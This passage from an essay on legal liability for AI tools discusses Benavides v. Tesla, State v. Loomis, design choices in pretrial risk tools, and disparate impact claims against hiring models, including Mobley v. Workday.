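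Examining the design therefore helps with errors that a professional could have avoided given the right information. It does little for a patient whose image the model misread despite even lighting. To help such patients, Selbst looked beyond negligence to strict liability, insurance or regulation before release. He doubted that product liability would help them, because a model that makes some mistakes isn't necessarily defective, and it is hard to show that a better model would have avoided a particular mistake.

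In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan is more willing to let courts develop negligence law step by step. One proposal is to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a general-purpose model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. That wouldn't help the cancer patient, who is already owed a duty but has difficulty proving a breach.

### Dividing the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*

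With partly automated cars, the limit is usually the driver's attention. A driver can see that the car is about to hit something, but people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over within seconds. Selbst thought courts could either demand exceptional alertness from anyone who uses such a car, or accept that the average driver can't be that alert and leave more victims uncompensated. He also drew on the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

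A Florida jury faced this problem in 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

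In *Benavides*, Tesla blamed the driver. That defense had succeeded in an earlier trial over a fatal crash, where the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But the victims in *Benavides* were bystanders, and the judge ruled before trial that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

The plaintiffs' argument closely resembles the lighting example. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's manuals told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. The plaintiffs said that Tesla should also have used the car's location to keep drivers from using Autopilot on roads other than the large ones it was designed for. The equivalent in the hospital would be software that measures the lighting and rejects badly lit pictures. Selbst and colleagues don't consider this, but it might cost less than retraining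 the model or refitting the hospitals.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and put most of the blame on McGee. It held Tesla liable for $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

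Tesla appealed, and its position is that carmakers don't insure the world against reckless drivers (Stempel, 2026). Business groups told the appeals court in July 2026 that the verdict would force manufacturers to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending at that time. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked for a reversal or, failing that, a cut in the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would bring the punitive award to about $128 million.

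The verdict is a useful correction to "Deconstructing Design Decisions", which says that where a boundary is clear, responsibility falls on either the developer or the user. The jury divided responsibility between them, so McGee took only part of the blame, whereas a moral crumple zone would have absorbed all of it. But the case is a weak test of Selbst's worry about attention, because McGee had stopped looking at the road altogether. A driver who was watching but reacted two seconds late would be a harder case.

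### *State v. Loomis*

Nobody can sue a judge for damages over a careless sentence, so defendants usually dispute risk scores by challenging the sentence itself. In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis argued that the use of a proprietary risk score in his presentence report violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2016. It held that a sentencing judge may consider the score but may not let it determine the sentence. It reasoned in part that judges have the discretion and information they need to disagree with a score when appropriate.

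Selbst and colleagues question whether judges have that information. A judge can't tell when to distrust a score without knowing something about how its developers produced it. The court could have asked about the training data or other things that affect accuracy. The judge is in much the same position as the doctor with the pure black box, except that the doctor is told to trust the tool and the judge is told to trust it somewhat.

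The court required more than "Deconstructing Design Decisions" suggests. Presentence reports that include the score must warn judges about its limits, including that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. The warning makes the court's decision harder to defend in one respect, because the justices knew that sentencing was outside the tool's intended use and allowed it anyway.

### What a pretrial score predicts

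Bail decisions show more clearly what a judge might need to know. Pretrial risk tools estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released. Selbst and colleagues draw on a 2022 survey of these tools by Pascal König and Tobias Krafft and discuss several choices the developers make.

One design decision is whether to build a forecasting model or a causal one. A forecasting model finds patterns in past cases and estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court without help. Suppose it gives a lot of weight to unemployment and rates an unemployed person with a clean record as high-risk. Helping this person find a job wouldn't necessarily get them to court, since unemployment might only be correlated with whatever keeps people away.

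A causal model is meant to estimate what an intervention would change. One technique, propensity score matching, compares people who received help with people who were about equally likely to receive it but didn't. In child welfare, Amanda Coston and colleagues have worked on causal models that estimate the effect of visiting a family.

"Deconstructing Design Decisions" says that a government that wants to improve outcomes should reject a forecasting tool. That seems too strong, because a forecast can at least show where to send help, even if it can't show what kind would work. Causal estimates also have a weakness, since matching can account only for recorded differences. But a judge who reads a forecast as a list of causes will choose the wrong bail conditions, and that mistake is easy to make if nobody has explained what kind of model produced the forecast.

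Another choice is the target variable, the outcome the model is trained to predict. Many tools use any missed court date. The law is mainly concerned with people who flee or deliberately stay away, but people also miss court because they forget or misunderstand the summons. Researchers have found that clearer forms and text-message reminders improve attendance, which suggests that many absences are ordinary mistakes. A model could predict missed dates well and still be poor at identifying the few people who intend to flee.

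Developers may have practical reasons for combining the two. Court records may not distinguish them, and deliberate flight may be too rare for a model to learn easily.

In Colorado, however, a better target may have been available. Researchers at the University of Northern Colorado tested the state's pretrial assessment tool, found problems with bias and proposed a revised version in 2020. Both versions predicted whether a defendant would miss even one court appearance or face a new charge. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado pointed out that the researchers had been able to separate the absences that led a court to impose a sanction from the rest. It argued that these "high-consequence" absences were common enough to serve as the target.

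The ACLU also objected that the revised tool used earlier missed court dates as an input and substantially overpredicted risk for Black and Hispanic defendants compared with white ones. The ACLU urged the state to use neither version.

The criticism of the target is persuasive because the alternative came from the researchers' own data, much as the experts in *Rider* could describe a car that someone could have built. But the ACLU's target isn't neutral either, because a sanction depends on how a judge reacted to an absence as well as on what the defendant did. If judges punish some groups more readily for the same conduct, a model trained on sanctions will learn that disparity too.

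### Where to set the threshold

A model usually produces a probability, and someone has to decide how high the probability must be before the tool flags a defendant as a risk. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 150 would miss court if released.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants flagged | 300 | 80 |
| Flagged, and would miss court | 110 | 55 |
| Flagged, but would appear | 190 | 25 |
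| Not flagged, but would miss court | 40 | 95 |
| Correct results overall | 77% | 88% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, even though the high threshold scores better on it. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about the 850 people who appear, so it would score 85%, higher than the low threshold, without identifying anyone who fails to appear.

Comparing the errors is more informative. Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 55 more people who would miss court and wrongly flags 165 more who would not. Choosing the low threshold therefore means accepting three extra false alarms for each extra absence caught. Selbst and colleagues recall William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. They argue that the legal system should choose this balance, and that courts shouldn't inherit it from a developer.

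Whether a three-to-one ratio is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. The low threshold is well worth using if they get a text message, but very hard to defend if they go to jail. The developer often doesn't control what happens to them, which is another example of the framing trap.

The target variable matters here too. Suppose only 20 of the 150 absentees would flee. Even if the low threshold caught all 20, they would make up less than 7% of the 300 people flagged, and a judge who reads "high risk" as "likely to flee" would be wrong about the other 280.

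### When to examine the tool

Judges usually decide bail quickly, and few could study a validation report between defendants. Selbst and colleagues accept that this kind of analysis may be impractical in individual hearings, but they argue that it also belongs in the earlier decision about whether to adopt the tool.

That is sensible, and it fits Selbst's earlier point that a doctor's reliance on a tool is reasonable only if it was reasonable to adopt the tool. Some of the results could also be summarized for the judge at the hearing. A judge can understand that 190 of every 300 flagged defendants would have come to court anyway.

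But a court system choosing software is acting as an administrator. It may face no opposing party with its own expert, and it may not have to publish its reasons. The best evidence that courts can examine design comes from contested lawsuits, so it doesn't show that they would do as well when choosing software. In Colorado, an advocacy group made the criticisms that an opponent would have made in court.

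Appeals can partly make up for this, because they give judges more time and can settle a question for many later cases. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had written arguments from both sides about a tool that judges across the state could use. It could have asked, on behalf of all of them, what the score predicted and who had set the thresholds.

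## When an employer buys a hiring model that discriminates

Like a doctor using a diagnostic program, an employer that buys software to screen job applicants usually can't see how the software reaches its results. But in what lawyers call a disparate impact claim, an employer can be liable for a selection method with unequal effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. Such claims matter a lot for machine learning because intent is so hard to show. Páez (2021) points out that proving someone deliberately trained an algorithm to be biased requires either direct evidence of unlawful classification or circumstantial evidence that discrimination was the main cause of the decision.

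Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, a disparate impact claim has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice has an unequal effect on a protected group, such as women or Black applicants.
2. The employer can respond that the practice is a business necessity, which in most courts means little more than showing that it is related to the job.
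3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer's purpose and that the employer refused to use it.

Selbst and colleagues expect most employers to establish business necessity easily. A tool that a vendor advertises as the best available predictor of job performance is plainly job-related, and the employer can add that it couldn't have built or altered the model itself. They consider this a fair point, since few employers have the staff to train a model. But if a court treats the software as fixed, the applicant can't propose a better version of it and has to find a rival product that was on sale, worked as well and discriminated less.

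### Two models with the same accuracy

In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer wants to interview 64 of the 200.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 40 | 34 |
| Women selected | 24 | 30 |
| Women's selection rate as a share of men's | 60% | 88% |
| Selected applicants who would do the job well | 48 of 64 | 48 of 64 |

The employer gets equally good candidates from either model, but model A rejects six more women than model B. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, it is evidence of an unequal effect if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. The selection rate for women is well below that threshold under model A but meets it under model B.

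If the vendor sold model A but could have trained model B, then B is a less discriminatory alternative and the rejected women have a strong claim. But if the court treats A as fixed, the women can't use B as an alternative in their claim, even though the applicants, the job and the statute are the same.

B is a realistic possibility because many different models can be equally accurate on the same problem, which researchers call model multiplicity. Selbst and colleagues cite 2022 work by Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas showing that the model a developer ends up with often depends on arbitrary starting conditions. Two training runs can produce models that make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. Developers can therefore often reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, though Selbst and colleagues concede that this isn't always easy.

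Proving that B exists for a particular product is harder than knowing that such models often exist. Somebody has to train B, which takes suitable data, including each applicant's sex, and then test it on people they didn't use to choose it. If an expert trains a thousand models and picks the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be small partly by luck, and a difference of six women out of 100 is small enough for luck to matter.

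The employer may also worry about being sued by applicants who would have done better under model A. Title VII forbids adjusting test scores by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city could not throw out promotion exam results because of their racial effects unless it had strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. A vendor that chooses model B before anyone applies is probably safer than an employer that reranks people who already have scores, since nobody has yet lost a place they had earned. But a cautious lawyer might still advise the employer to keep model A.

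### HireZone and the burden of proof

Selbst and colleagues thought in 2023 that employers had little opportunity to compare products. Only a few vendors sold products for each use, and they neither tested regularly for discrimination nor published audits. Courts also tend to defer to employers about what is good for the business. An applicant who had to find a better product on the market would therefore probably lose the case.

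"Deconstructing Design Decisions" uses an imaginary company, HireZone, to show that the finished product is itself open to question. HireZone sells one product named "Los Angeles" and another named "Salt Lake City". A startup in Los Angeles buys the Salt Lake City version because it is cheaper and, the startup insists, basically the same. No court would accept that claim without evidence, perhaps from an expert. Yet an employer that buys a single product called a "hiring algorithm" makes a similar assumption, that one model suits applicants everywhere, and usually nobody asks it for evidence.

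"Deconstructing Design Decisions" concludes that a court could sometimes make the employer prove that the boundary was in the right place. It draws on law professor Pauline Kim, who argued that the business necessity defense should require employers using these models to show that the models are not overly discriminatory. Other scholars had proposed different limits on the defense. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich would reject a correlation if the employer could explain it only by its connection to a protected group. Selbst and Barocas suggested in 2018 that courts could reject models built on relationships no human can understand, unless documentation justified the decisions behind the models.

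The HireZone example is a good argument against using a model on the wrong population, but models A and B differ in another way. A vendor could train both on Los Angeles applicants, sell A in Los Angeles, and still leave six more women without interviews than if it had sold B. Documentation stating which populations the tool suits would make the employer responsible for checking the match, much as specifying "uniformly lit images" made the hospital responsible for lighting. But the employer still wouldn't learn from that documentation that B was possible.

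The statute also limits how far a court can go. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly required the employer to prove business necessity and the applicant to prove the alternative. A judge can't swap those burdens, but can decide how much an employer must show to establish necessity, a term the statute leaves undefined. It seems a judge could therefore require the employer to show that someone tested the model on people like the employer's own applicants, and to disclose the results. Requiring the employer to prove that no fairer model was possible would leave the applicant with almost nothing to prove, and an appeals court might well object. Kim's proposal is therefore easier to defend in a modest form.

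Another obstacle is that the employer must have refused the alternative model, and it can hardly refuse one that nobody has offered. The applicant's lawyers could train B themselves and offer it during the lawsuit, but only if they can get the data.

### Is it fair to blame the buyer?

An employer that can't inspect a model can still count its results. In the invented example, the figures of 40 and 24 come from the employer's own records, and anyone in the personnel office could compare them. A large company can also ask for test results before it signs a contract, or pay for its own tests. A firm that hires three people a year can do much less, because it has too few results to tell a biased model from chance.

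Employees who win a disparate impact claim under Title VII can't get compensatory or punitive damages, but a court can order the employer to change the practice and can award back pay. Ordering a blameless buyer to stop using model A is easier to justify than punishing the buyer.

Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar accept that some employers should escape liability, such as one that shopped around or one whose vendor advertised the tool as less discriminatory than it turned out to be. They want the court to look at the alternatives before deciding this. But if the market makes shopping around impossible, as they also argue, it is strange to excuse employers for doing it. Relying on a vendor's advertising is a more realistic excuse, though a court should probably ask whether the employer ever checked the vendor's claims against its own hiring figures.

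An employer has a weaker excuse if it helped to build the model. If it chose the training data or the definition of a good worker, it can't point to the finished software and say there was no alternative. It can still argue that the model was the best option, but it has to do more to prove it. "Deconstructing Design Decisions" compares this to the component parts rule in product liability, under which a supplier can be liable if it helps to build its part into the finished product.

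That comparison is sound, but it could encourage employers to stay ignorant. A company that helps design the model, perhaps to reduce bias, takes on responsibility that a company buying off the shelf avoids. Lawyers might therefore advise employers not to ask for anything or examine the model. Giving off-the-shelf buyers some burden of proof would reduce this incentive, which is a better argument for Kim's proposal than HireZone is.

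### The comparison with tort law

The component parts rule belongs to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence and product liability. Selbst and colleagues think discrimination law does a similar job. When someone has suffered a discriminatory harm, the court decides whether the defendant is responsible, someone else is, or the harm was essentially an accident. Some scholars call Title VII a "statutory tort", and David Oppenheimer argued in 1993 that discrimination law has much in common with negligence. Others object to the label. Selbst and colleagues say they need only the narrower point that business necessity and the search for alternatives are ways of deciding responsibility.

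The narrower point holds, but negligence and disparate impact law differ in two ways. Reasonable care defeats a negligence claim, but it doesn't defeat a disparate impact claim if the practice has nothing to do with the job. An injured patient can also sue the company that made a defective product, whereas Title VII covers employers, employment agencies, unions and their agents, but not software developers as such. If the court decides that "somebody else" was responsible for model A, the rejected women may have nobody left to sue. Selbst's CV lists an article in progress called *Artificial Intelligence and the Discrimination Injury*.

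### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is trying to close that gap by suing the vendor. He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and he says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, a maker of human resources software. All of them turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose qualifications, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

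Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed his disparate impact claims to go ahead in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and held that Workday was not an employment agency. But the federal statutes on race, age and disability all define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she found it plausible that Workday was such an agent.

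Her reasoning depended on what the software did. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* describes two allegations that mattered: that Workday's customers had handed over the job of rejecting applicants, and that the software did more than apply their criteria by rote. The law firm Seyfarth notes that she contrasted the software with spreadsheets and email, which are not agents because nobody has delegated responsibility to them.

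The judge's approach is close to what "Deconstructing Design Decisions" recommends. She did not accept "software vendor" as a complete description of Workday, and looked at which part of the hiring decision its product had taken over. She also wrote that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party. That weakens the off-the-shelf defense but doesn't defeat it, because an employer can admit responsibility for the screening and still argue that it was job-related.

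But she was assuming that Mobley's allegations were true. In Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and look only at qualifications. If the evidence shows that employers set the criteria and rejected the applicants, responsibility shifts back to the employers.

A later dispute was about whether two tools were one product. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let other applicants join the age discrimination claim. Workday wanted to leave out people screened with HiredScore, which it had bought in 2024, arguing that it was a separate product with different algorithms. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge included them in July 2025 and left those arguments for a later stage. She will eventually have to decide whether the differences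 between the products matter, which is the same question as in the HireZone problem.

Workday also argued that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, a view two federal appeals courts had taken, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin disagreed in March 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. According to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), she reasoned that an appeal would not bring the case materially closer to an end while the parties were still gathering evidence.

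Gathering that evidence has been difficult. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 ruling by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that Workday hadn't waived the privilege by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet.

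She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday's contract gives ownership of that data to the customers, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains, so the court found that Workday didn't control it. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. But the plaintiffs won access to the workforce reports Workday files with the government, because Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants.

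In terms of the invented example, the customers hold the records that would show 40 men and 24 women, Workday holds what an expert would need to look for model B, and applicants have neither. This supports putting some of the burden on the employer, which already has the records and can ask the vendor for the rest of the evidence before signing a contract. An employer that expected to need test results in court would also have a reason to reject a vendor that kept them privileged.

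### Who enforces the law now

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, used to investigate disparate impact complaints, which could spare applicants some of this work. It also supported Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. The guidance on AI hiring tools that the EEOC cited at the time has since been deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

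In April 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to deprioritize disparate impact enforcement. That September the EEOC ordered its staff to close every investigation based on disparate impact. Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, had complained that Amazon's quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this affected women more than men. She sued the EEOC for dropping her case, and a federal judge dismissed the suit in November because she lacked standing, the right to bring that claim in court. The judge suggested that she sue Amazon directly. In December the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money.

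Banks (2026) argues for the opposite policy, a stronger disparate impact approach, because AI will often perpetuate racial disparities even when no one intends to discriminate. The executive order didn't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. But they now have to pay for the investigation themselves, and many don't know that an employer used AI on their application. Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters more than it did when Selbst and colleagues were writing.

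California law has partly filled the gap. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain a June 2026 ruling in which Judge Lin let the plaintiffs use the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated conduct, so Workday could be liable even if its customers were not. That rule addresses the problem of the blameless buyer better than anything in Title VII does.

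Judge Lin also rejected Workday's objection that many applicants lived and sought jobs outside California. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, and she held that a state can regulate wrongful conduct within its borders. The same reasoning would be less useful against a vendor that builds and operates its software in another state.
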